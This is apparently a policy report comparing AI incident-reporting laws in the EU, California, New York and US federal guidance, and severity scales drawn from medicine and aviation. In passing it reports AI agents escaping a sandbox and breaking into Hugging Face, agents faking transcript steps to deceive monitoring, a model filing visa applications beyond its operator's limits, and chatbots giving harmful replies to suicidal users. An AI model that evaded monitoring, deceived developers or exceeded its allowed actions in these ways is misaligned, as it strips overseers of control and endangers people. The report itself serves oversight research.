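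- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

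A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have helped somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An event that causes no physical injury and no more than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if it involves deception.

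Some deaths wouldn't qualify under California's definition either. If a chatbot's replies contribute to one user's suicide, as Adam Raine's parents allege, nobody has stolen the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold of 50. In the EU, a death that a model indirectly led to would be a serious incident, although the company could still dispute the cause. California's definition suits a legislature worried about disasters, so a low count under it wouldn't show that AI seldom hurts people.

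Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The form requires the same four items as New York's, including the reasons the incident qualifies, but not the number of people hurt. Members of the public can use the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but they must also explain why the event meets the legal definition, which few injured people could do. The office must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public.

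The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES will instead produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If a summary records no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred, none crossed the threshold or companies failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, has said it's unclear whether anyone is complying with the law.

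### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act also adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in both New York and Illinois. Shared definitions let officials compare records between states. But if the definition leaves out a kind of event, both California's and New York's figures will omit it, so neither state's figures can be used to find what the other's missed.

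The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary, but they cover any "control incident", in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits. This category is much broader than any in the state laws because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed would probably qualify as a control incident, but not as a critical safety incident in California. The process that the White House wanted after Anthropic disclosed the applications in October 2026 falls short of a rule with a deadline and a penalty.

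Under SB 53, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, and would violate California law by breaking them. The voluntary practices might qualify if a future version included firm reporting standards.

| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Events without physical injury |
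|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Infrastructure, rights, property, environment |
| EU, general-purpose models | Developer of a highly capable model | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code |
| California | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Deception of the developer, or over $1 billion in damage |
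| New York | Large frontier developer | The same as California | 72 hours | The same as California |
| Federal practices | Any organisation that follows them | Control incident, among others | None that binds | Yes |

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later told the site that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

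Three of the four kinds of incident plainly did not require a report from OpenAI, because nobody reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which appears only in the definition of deception and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to find out how well models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

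Deception is the one kind of incident that deserves a closer look. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents faked steps in their own transcripts, which looks like a deceptive technique aimed at the developer's monitoring. It is harder to say whether the faking also demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the law gives no measure of the increase and the faking was small in scale. A reasonable official could decide either way. But Snow gave his answer 16 days before these findings, the best evidence for the deception category, were made public.

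Legislators considered requiring companies to report hacking in which no one was harmed, but dropped this from the final version of SB 53 (Winshell, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025). After the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and in November he announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026), although in state officials'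 view OpenAI had never been required to tell them about it.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, and lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), written for a company that sells AI training, doubts that the Act required the report.

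The law is unclear in at least two ways. First, the Act's list of serious results doesn't include cyberattacks, so someone has to argue that copying data from a company's servers seriously harmed property or breached a rights obligation. The code of practice fills this gap with a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the code is voluntary. Second, the Act's definition refers to AI systems, while Article 55 is about models. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft guidance and points developers to the code and to separate guidelines.

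The other uncertainty is whether the Act covers a model that its developer hasn't released. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may. The question mattered less in this case because one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. If the next break-in involves only an unreleased model, the developer will have a better argument for not reporting it, even though that model may well be more dangerous than a released one.

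A notification doesn't guarantee that the regulator learns much. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. With a working reporting system, the Commission should already have known the number of incidents.

### The case for counting near misses

If companies have to report only injuries, regulators will hear about a dangerous fault only after it has hurt someone. GovAI's brief on reporting regimes therefore recommends requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

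OpenAI's timeline gives a rough idea of how much a duty to report near misses could have helped. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents crashed OpenAI's package store on July 4, but a report on that would not have been due until July 19, eight days after the break-in. New York's 72-hour deadline would have left a few days' warning. Under the 15-day deadline, the duty would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the earlier messages as a near miss and somebody at the agency had understood them better than OpenAI's own staff did.

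The English health service offers some support from a field with far more experience. Until 2022, NHS hospitals had to decide whether an event met the definition of a "serious incident" and, if it did, investigate it, normally within 60 working days. NHS England then replaced this system with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which abolished the threshold. Hospitals now plan which kinds of event to study based on what they expect to learn, so they can investigate a near miss thoroughly and spend less time on another fall of a familiar kind. They must still investigate a few kinds of event, including deaths probably due to problems in care.

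This change is good evidence that people who had used severity for years to decide what to investigate found it a poor guide to which events they could learn from. It's weaker evidence for making companies report near misses to a regulator, because NHS England changed which events hospitals investigate, and staff were already recording incidents of all grades in national systems. The new framework also lets hospitals choose what to investigate. An AI company with the same freedom might avoid investigating its most embarrassing events by claiming it had little to learn from them, which is presumably why GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious events.

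### Too many reports, and nobody acting on them

The usual objection to requiring reports of near misses is that there would be too many. If every corrected rating at the invented hospital were a reportable near miss, the hospital would send 40 reports a month, and a thousand hospitals with the same tool would send 40,000. AI agents could produce far more, since one developer may run hundreds of thousands of tests and an agent can try a forbidden action many times in each. The Commission uses this argument to defend its own filter.

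The most troubling case for supporters of near-miss reporting is the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people on board the two aircraft. When the NTSB investigated, it examined existing records of flights around the airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

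The FAA had access to such data for years but did not move the helicopter route, which at one point could leave as little as 75 feet between a helicopter and an aeroplane coming in to land. The NTSB's final report criticised the FAA for failing to review the data and to act on earlier recommendations. American aviation has the most admired near-miss reporting in the world, so having reports doesn't ensure that anyone uses them.

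The reports contained a warning, but no rule required a review of the route, with someone responsible for its findings, once close encounters reached a set number. The 15,214 encounters, about 13 a day, were too many to investigate one by one, but one analyst could have studied each of the 85 closest, which came to roughly two a month. Those were also concentrated around one airport, so a map would have shown the problem.

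For AI, this suggests two thresholds. Companies could send regular counts of near misses by type, and a full narrative whenever only luck or a single remaining safeguard had prevented serious harm. A sudden rise in a count would oblige the company to investigate, even if no single event seemed important. Under the FDA's summary reporting, deaths ended up in files meant for routine malfunctions, so the counts would have to be public and an outsider would have to check samples of the events behind them. Wei and Heim treat compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a reporting system, and a voluntary channel could take events that fell below both thresholds.

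### What records could settle it

The argument depends on numbers that developers mostly already have. For each harmful incident in a given year, an investigator could search the developer's logs for earlier near misses of the same kind and note when staff first noticed one. The investigator would also need to count the similar near misses that weren't followed by harm. Without that count, the warnings before every disaster seem obvious, as OpenAI's messages in May do now.

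The case for compulsory reports of near misses would be strong if most harmful incidents had a recognisable near miss at least a month earlier, and if there were 20 such near misses for each harmful incident, because a regulator could read them all. If there were 20,000 for each, the useful reports would be too hard to find, and it would make more sense for companies to report counts, with a trigger for investigation. If most incidents had no earlier near miss, regulators would do better to spend their money on testing models.

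Those figures can't show whether anyone would act on a warning, which was the problem in Washington. To find out, regulators would need to record who was responsible for a repair after each near-miss report, whether they made it, and whether the same kind of event happened again. California's yearly summaries could include this information without identifying any company, but the law doesn't require it. A state that received no reports would also have nothing to follow up.

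## How to record severity and harm to people

A regulator who receives thousands of reports usually uses a severity grade to decide which to read first. In the invented hospital case, grading by actual severity ranks the injured patient far above the 40 wrong ratings that nurses corrected, while grading by potential severity can rank those errors first.

### Grading by outcome

NCC MERP (2022), a US council that works to prevent medication errors, publishes an index with nine categories:

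- A: circumstances that could cause an error
- B: an error that did not reach the patient
- C and D: an error that reached the patient without causing harm (D if staff had to monitor the patient or intervene to prevent harm)
- E and F: temporary harm (F if it led to a hospital stay or a longer one)
- G: permanent harm
- H: an error after which the patient needed treatment to stay alive
- I: death

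For actual harm, it's generally enough that the error "may have contributed", so nobody has to prove the cause before recording the injury. Harm includes emotional and psychological impairment. The order of the letters is debatable, because someone who needed resuscitation and recovered fully gets a later letter than someone with a permanent disability. Graders also often disagree: in *Development and Interrater Agreement of a Novel Classification System*, four doctors graded 174 cases using the index and reached a kappa of only 0.33. (Until 2022 the index's official chart showed death in green and "no error" in red. NCC MERP then changed the colours to match the severity.)

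NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines the two scales that English hospitals use, one for physical harm and one for psychological harm. Both run from none through low and moderate to severe, and the physical scale also has "fatal". The grade depends largely on how long the harm lasts. An injury that limits a patient's independence for less than six months is moderate, while a permanent one is severe. Staff must grade the actual harm, not what might have happened. They can change the grade later if they explain why in the narrative.

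The guidance also recommends discussing the grade with the patient where practical, which gives her some influence over a document she would otherwise seldom see. But it tells staff to choose "no psychological harm" if they aren't aware of any, so that answer can mean either that the patient said she was fine or that nobody asked her.

Aviation uses more concrete tests. Under Annex 13, the international standard for investigating air accidents, an event is an accident if someone is killed or seriously injured, or if the aircraft is badly damaged or missing. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch lists what makes an injury serious in *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004). The list includes injury to an internal organ, most broken bones, and a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within a week of the injury. A broken wrist therefore counts as serious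 however the airline describes it. The list has no test for whether an injury is permanent.

Annex 13 can also miss dangerous events, because it counts an event as an accident only if it happens while somebody is on board intending to fly. IFALPA's *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, gives the example of a fire on an empty Boeing 787 parked at Heathrow in 2013. The fire was above the cabin ceiling, in an area that typically has no means of detecting or putting out a fire. It would have been very dangerous in flight, but it didn't count as an accident.

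### Grading by what could have happened

Annex 13 also defines a "serious incident", in which an accident was highly probable but didn't happen. A note in the standard, quoted in the reference article *Serious Incident*, says the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Hong Kong's air accident investigator, the AAIA, considers whether the event could credibly have become an accident and how many defences, such as alarms, procedures or the crew's training, were left. If it could have, and few or no defences were left, the event is a serious incident. If several more defences would have had to fail, it is an ordinary incident.

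The European Risk Classification Scheme turns the same idea into a score. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), which made the scheme law, states that it grades an event's safety risk and not its actual outcome. The score combines the severity of the worst likely accident with how close the event came to it. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020) gives the method:

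1. Choose the type of accident that the event would most likely have become, such as a mid-air collision. There are ten types.
2. Estimate how many people that accident could have killed, which gives a letter: X for more than 100, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one death or a life-changing injury, and E for lesser injuries. (A means that no accident was likely.)
3. Find the barrier that stopped the event, and add its weight to the weights of any later barriers that would still have worked. There are eight barriers. Good design has a weight of 5, a warning system 3 and human vigilance 2. A last-moment recovery has a weight of 1, and so does a final barrier that includes luck.
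4. Convert the total into a digit from 0 to 9. Zero means that no barrier was left and the accident happened.

Suppose two large airliners are heading towards each other, a collision alarm prompts the crews to turn away, and nobody is hurt. The alarm adds 3 to the total. If a last-moment swerve or luck could still have saved them, those add 1 each, for a total of 5 and a score of X3. Now suppose the alarm fails and the crews swerve at the last moment. Again nobody is hurt, but the total is 2 and the score is X1, which is in the highest of the scheme's three risk bands.

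Every score also has a numerical value, so analysts can add events together. X1 is worth 100,000 points, while I0, the score for an accident that kills one person, is worth 10,000. A near-collision that hurt nobody can therefore count ten times as much as a death. This is reasonable for deciding what to repair first, but the points do not measure how many people were hurt.

The method would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation, which has a settled list of accident types. Experts disagree about the worst likely outcome when an AI agent breaks out of a test. For the Hugging Face break-in, one grader might name stolen data and another something much worse. Graders would probably agree more often about which safeguards were left, since they can use logs and system settings to help check.

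### The scales for AI incidents

MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse to its tracker's original ten types of harm. It gives no reasons, but the gaps these additions fill are easy to see. Hoffmann and Frase left psychological harm for a possible later edition of their scheme for the AI Incident Database. They chose types of intangible harm that were common in the database, mattered to policymakers and were fairly easy to assess. Under their scheme, a person might not count as harmed if a chatbot caused them severe distress but no physical injury or financial loss.

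The other two additions separate things that the older scheme groups together. Epistemic harm concerns what people came to know or believe, whereas "detrimental content" describes what a system produced. Images of child sexual abuse could also have gone under detrimental content, alongside misinformation. Giving these images their own type lets analysts count them separately, which matters because sexualisation and sexual exploitation made up a third of the incidents in Jiao and colleagues' study of children.

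Adding types also makes the tracker's lowest grade, "negligible", harder to interpret, because most incidents involve only a few of the 13 types and the grade includes incidents with no reported harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data from June 2026, which still had ten types. Of 1,498 incidents, 1,166 had a grade of 1 for direct financial harm. If 1 means "negligible", the grade doesn't show how many of those incidents involved a trivial loss, no loss or an unreported loss.

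The top of the scale is also surprisingly hard to reach. A 2018 entry about aeroplane passengers and crew, evidently the one on the Boeing 737 MAX, scores 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm, although the two crashes killed 346 people.

The OECD uses a single scale, from hazard to disaster, for both potential and actual harm, so a near miss that could have killed hundreds of people ranks below a minor injury. CSET's seven severity factors preserve more detail, but CSET doesn't combine them into a grade, so a regulator with a thousand reports would still have to work out which to read first.

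### One case on six scales

The table shows the invented triage case's grade on each scale. The medication and aviation scales were not designed for triage software, so the grades on those scales are analogies.

| Scale | The injured patient | The 40 corrected ratings |
|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP index | G, permanent harm | B, did not reach the patient |
| NHS England | Severe physical harm | No harm |
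| Annex 13 | Accident, if she was in hospital for over 48 hours or meets another test | Serious incidents if few or no other defences remained, otherwise incidents |
| European Risk Classification Scheme | I0, worth 10,000 points | I1 or I2 each, worth 40,000 or 4,000 points in total |
| OECD reporting form | Serious incident | Hazards |
| MIT tracker | Above negligible for physical harm | Negligible, if the database lists them at all |

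Most of these scales rank the patient's injury first and barely count the 40 corrections, but the European scheme can reverse that order. Every event gets the letter I, because a patient wrongly rated low risk could die or suffer a life-changing injury. The injured patient's case is an I0 because no barrier was left. In the other 40 cases, a nurse's vigilance, which has a weight of 2, stopped the error. If nothing else would have stopped it, each of those cases is an I1, worth 1,000 points, and together they outscore the patient's injury by four to one.

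But a doctor might have noticed some of those patients in time. That possibility adds a weight of 1 for late recovery, which makes each case an I2, worth 100 points. The 40 corrections then total less than half the points of the one injury. This one assumption about a weak safeguard changes the corrections' total tenfold and determines whether it is larger than the injury's.

Neither order is wrong. Someone who has to explain the injury to the patient, or count how many people AI tools hurt last year, needs to know the outcome. Someone deciding whether to switch the tool off should care more about the 40, because they show that the fault recurs. But a hospital that graded only potential could report a total of 50,000 points without revealing that anyone was hurt.

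### Counting people instead of incidents

Both kinds of grade describe an incident, and a single incident can harm nobody or thousands of people. When an incident affects more than ten patients, NHS England asks staff to record details only for the patient who suffered the most serious harm and to describe the rest in the narrative. Its national figures count each incident once, by its worst physical harm. If the triage tool permanently impaired 30 patients and the hospital recorded that as one incident, the national total of severe incidents would rise by one.

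NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) lists 3,611 severe and 4,126 fatal incidents for January to March 2026. In its table, 94.2% of incidents involved low or no physical harm. That percentage leaves out psychological harm, because NHS England doesn't yet trust those grades. It also leaves out 64,223 incidents, 8% of those recorded, for which the number of patients was unknown. NHS England presumes that these incidents involved no patients, and its early checks suggest that this may be right.

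The gap between incidents and people is much wider in the AI databases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, wanted to know whether chatbots were becoming more harmful to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. They asked how many conversations each year involved a US user seeking support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The answer depended heavily on what they counted:

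| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Cases those entries stand for, as a language model judged them | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

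To get the figures in the second row, a language model read each entry and set a lowest and highest number of cases, and a program added them up. Both entries for 2024 concerned one person's suicide. Of the 12 for 2025, six concerned individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composites that described many cases at once:

- a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI
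- a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts
- an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote harms such as suicide

Two entries, OpenAI's statement and the assessment of chatbot characters, account for nearly the whole range. Judging by the digits, the model probably gave them round numbers that total 10,000 at the low end and 110,000 at the high end. The other ten entries would then have added 14 to 25 cases.

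The jump from 2 to at least 10,014 mostly reflects the publication of two documents about large numbers of people, not a 5,000-fold rise in harm. One of them may not measure harm caused by AI, because a user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts hasn't necessarily received a harmful reply. Counting this way also penalises companies for being open, since OpenAI could have kept its statement out of the 2025 total by not publishing it.

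### Comparing harm with exposure

The number of harmful conversations can rise because chatbots get worse or because more people use them. Mengesha and colleagues therefore also estimated exposure, the total number of conversations in which a harmful reply could have occurred.

They started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to their estimate of weekly US chatbot users, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Then they multiplied by the share of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

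The result was 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. As a share of exposure, harm fell from 60% to about 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating", their term for rising exposure with falling harm per exposure. They warn readers to always look at the totals too. The warning is necessary because someone who saw only the label would not guess that harmful conversations had increased by 1.6 million.

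The comparison is still much better than counting database entries, but the fall depends entirely on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI measured its replies on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots, including character chatbots popular with teenagers, behaved like OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues give a probability of only 59% for "mitigating", 32% for no clear classification, and 10% for "escalating".

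The 4 million are conversations, and one person can have many of them. A harmful reply also doesn't always lead to an injury, so nobody can work out from this figure how many people chatbots hurt.

### Why severity grades should not be averaged

Averaging severity grades on a scale from 1 to 5 can hide an injury. If the injured triage patient has a 3 and the 40 corrected ratings have a 1 each, the average is 1.05, or roughly "negligible".

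Averaging severity grades has a more basic problem than hiding the worst case. It assumes that the gaps between levels are equal, but the grades are ordinal, so they give only the order of the levels. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Harmonics* that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing that the two gaps are equal.

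Suppose one AI tool has two incidents at grade 3, and another has one at grade 1 and one at grade 4. The first tool looks worse, with an average of 3 against 2.5. If the five grades are renumbered as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, their order stays the same. But the first tool's average is still 3 while the second's rises to 5.5, so the second tool now looks worse even though the incidents are the same.

The European aviation scheme avoids this problem by giving every score an explicit value. An accident that kills between 2 and 19 people counts as much as ten accidents that each kill one. Anyone who disagrees with that judgment can see it and recalculate the totals using their own values.

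Giudici and colleagues try to avoid assigning values. They start from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unevenly a country's income is divided, and the Gini index, which summarises that unevenness in one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several measurements at once. This suits MIT's data, in which each type of harm had three separate grades: direct, indirect and inferred from the description. For each type, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each level in all three sets of grades, then measured how unevenly the counts were spread over the five levels.

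This method keeps direct harm separate from inferred harm, whereas an average would mix them. It also gives the same result whether "catastrophic" is scored as 5 or 500, but only because it ignores the order of the levels. A type of harm whose incidents were all catastrophic would therefore get the same index as one whose incidents were all negligible.

Environmental harm, for example, has the highest index of the ten types, at 0.461. The formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same grade, so nearly all the incidents must share one. That grade must be 1, because environmental harm ranks last on an earlier measure from Vei and colleagues, which does take the order of the grades into account. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, but they suggest that the types with the highest indexes may deserve closer examination. A regulator who followed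 that suggestion would start with environmental harm, which hardly appears in the data.

The earlier measure is also flawed because it is the average position on the scale, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it still treats the gaps between levels as equal. For most purposes it would be safer to publish the number of incidents at each level, as NHS England does, with a separate row for "unknown". Readers could then see one severe injury among 40 harmless events.

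### Fields for a faithful record

The fields below are drawn from the evidence on wording, coding and severity, but no organisation uses this exact list. Each field addresses a failure in a real or invented report, and the last column shows a possible entry for the triage case.

| Field | A failure it addresses | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed, as a lowest and highest number | One "injury" report to the FDA covered as many as 1,175 patients | At least 1; highest number unknown until the hospital checks other low ratings |
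| Kind of harm and how long it lasts | The invented hospital's board read only of an "adverse outcome" | Physical impairment, permanent |
| Actual severity | A manufacturer coded a patient's death in an MRI scanner as an injury | Severe |
| Potential severity, and which safeguards remained | NASA treated foam strikes as damage to repair between flights | Death; nurses caught 40 similar errors; other safeguards unknown |
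| "Unknown" as a different answer from "none" | MIT's "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm | Psychological harm: unknown |
| Source of each judgment | Anthropic relied on Claude's own statements about what it believed | Impairment: medical record. Low rating: the tool's log |
| Revision history, with reasons | Anthropic's first account left out a deleted user account | "Delayed assessment" changed to "permanent impairment" after diagnosis |

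A range for the number of people can be too wide to help much, as 10,014 to 110,025 was. It is still more informative than "12 incidents", provided the source field shows that a language model estimated it from short descriptions. A reader who distrusts the estimate can then discard the composite entries and keep the individual cases.

A nurse at the end of a shift can't fill in all seven fields, and a long form would discourage reporting. NHS England accepts a best guess in the first record and lets other staff correct it later. Likewise, a first AI incident report could cover only who was hurt and how, and the reporter could answer "unknown" to both. Safety staff could add the rest after seeing the records and speaking to the patient.

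Potential severity is the easiest field to manipulate. The European scheme lets graders assume that a safeguard would have worked, so a company that wanted a low score could assume that several would have worked. The record should name each safeguard assumed to work and give the evidence for that assumption, so someone outside the company can redo the calculation.
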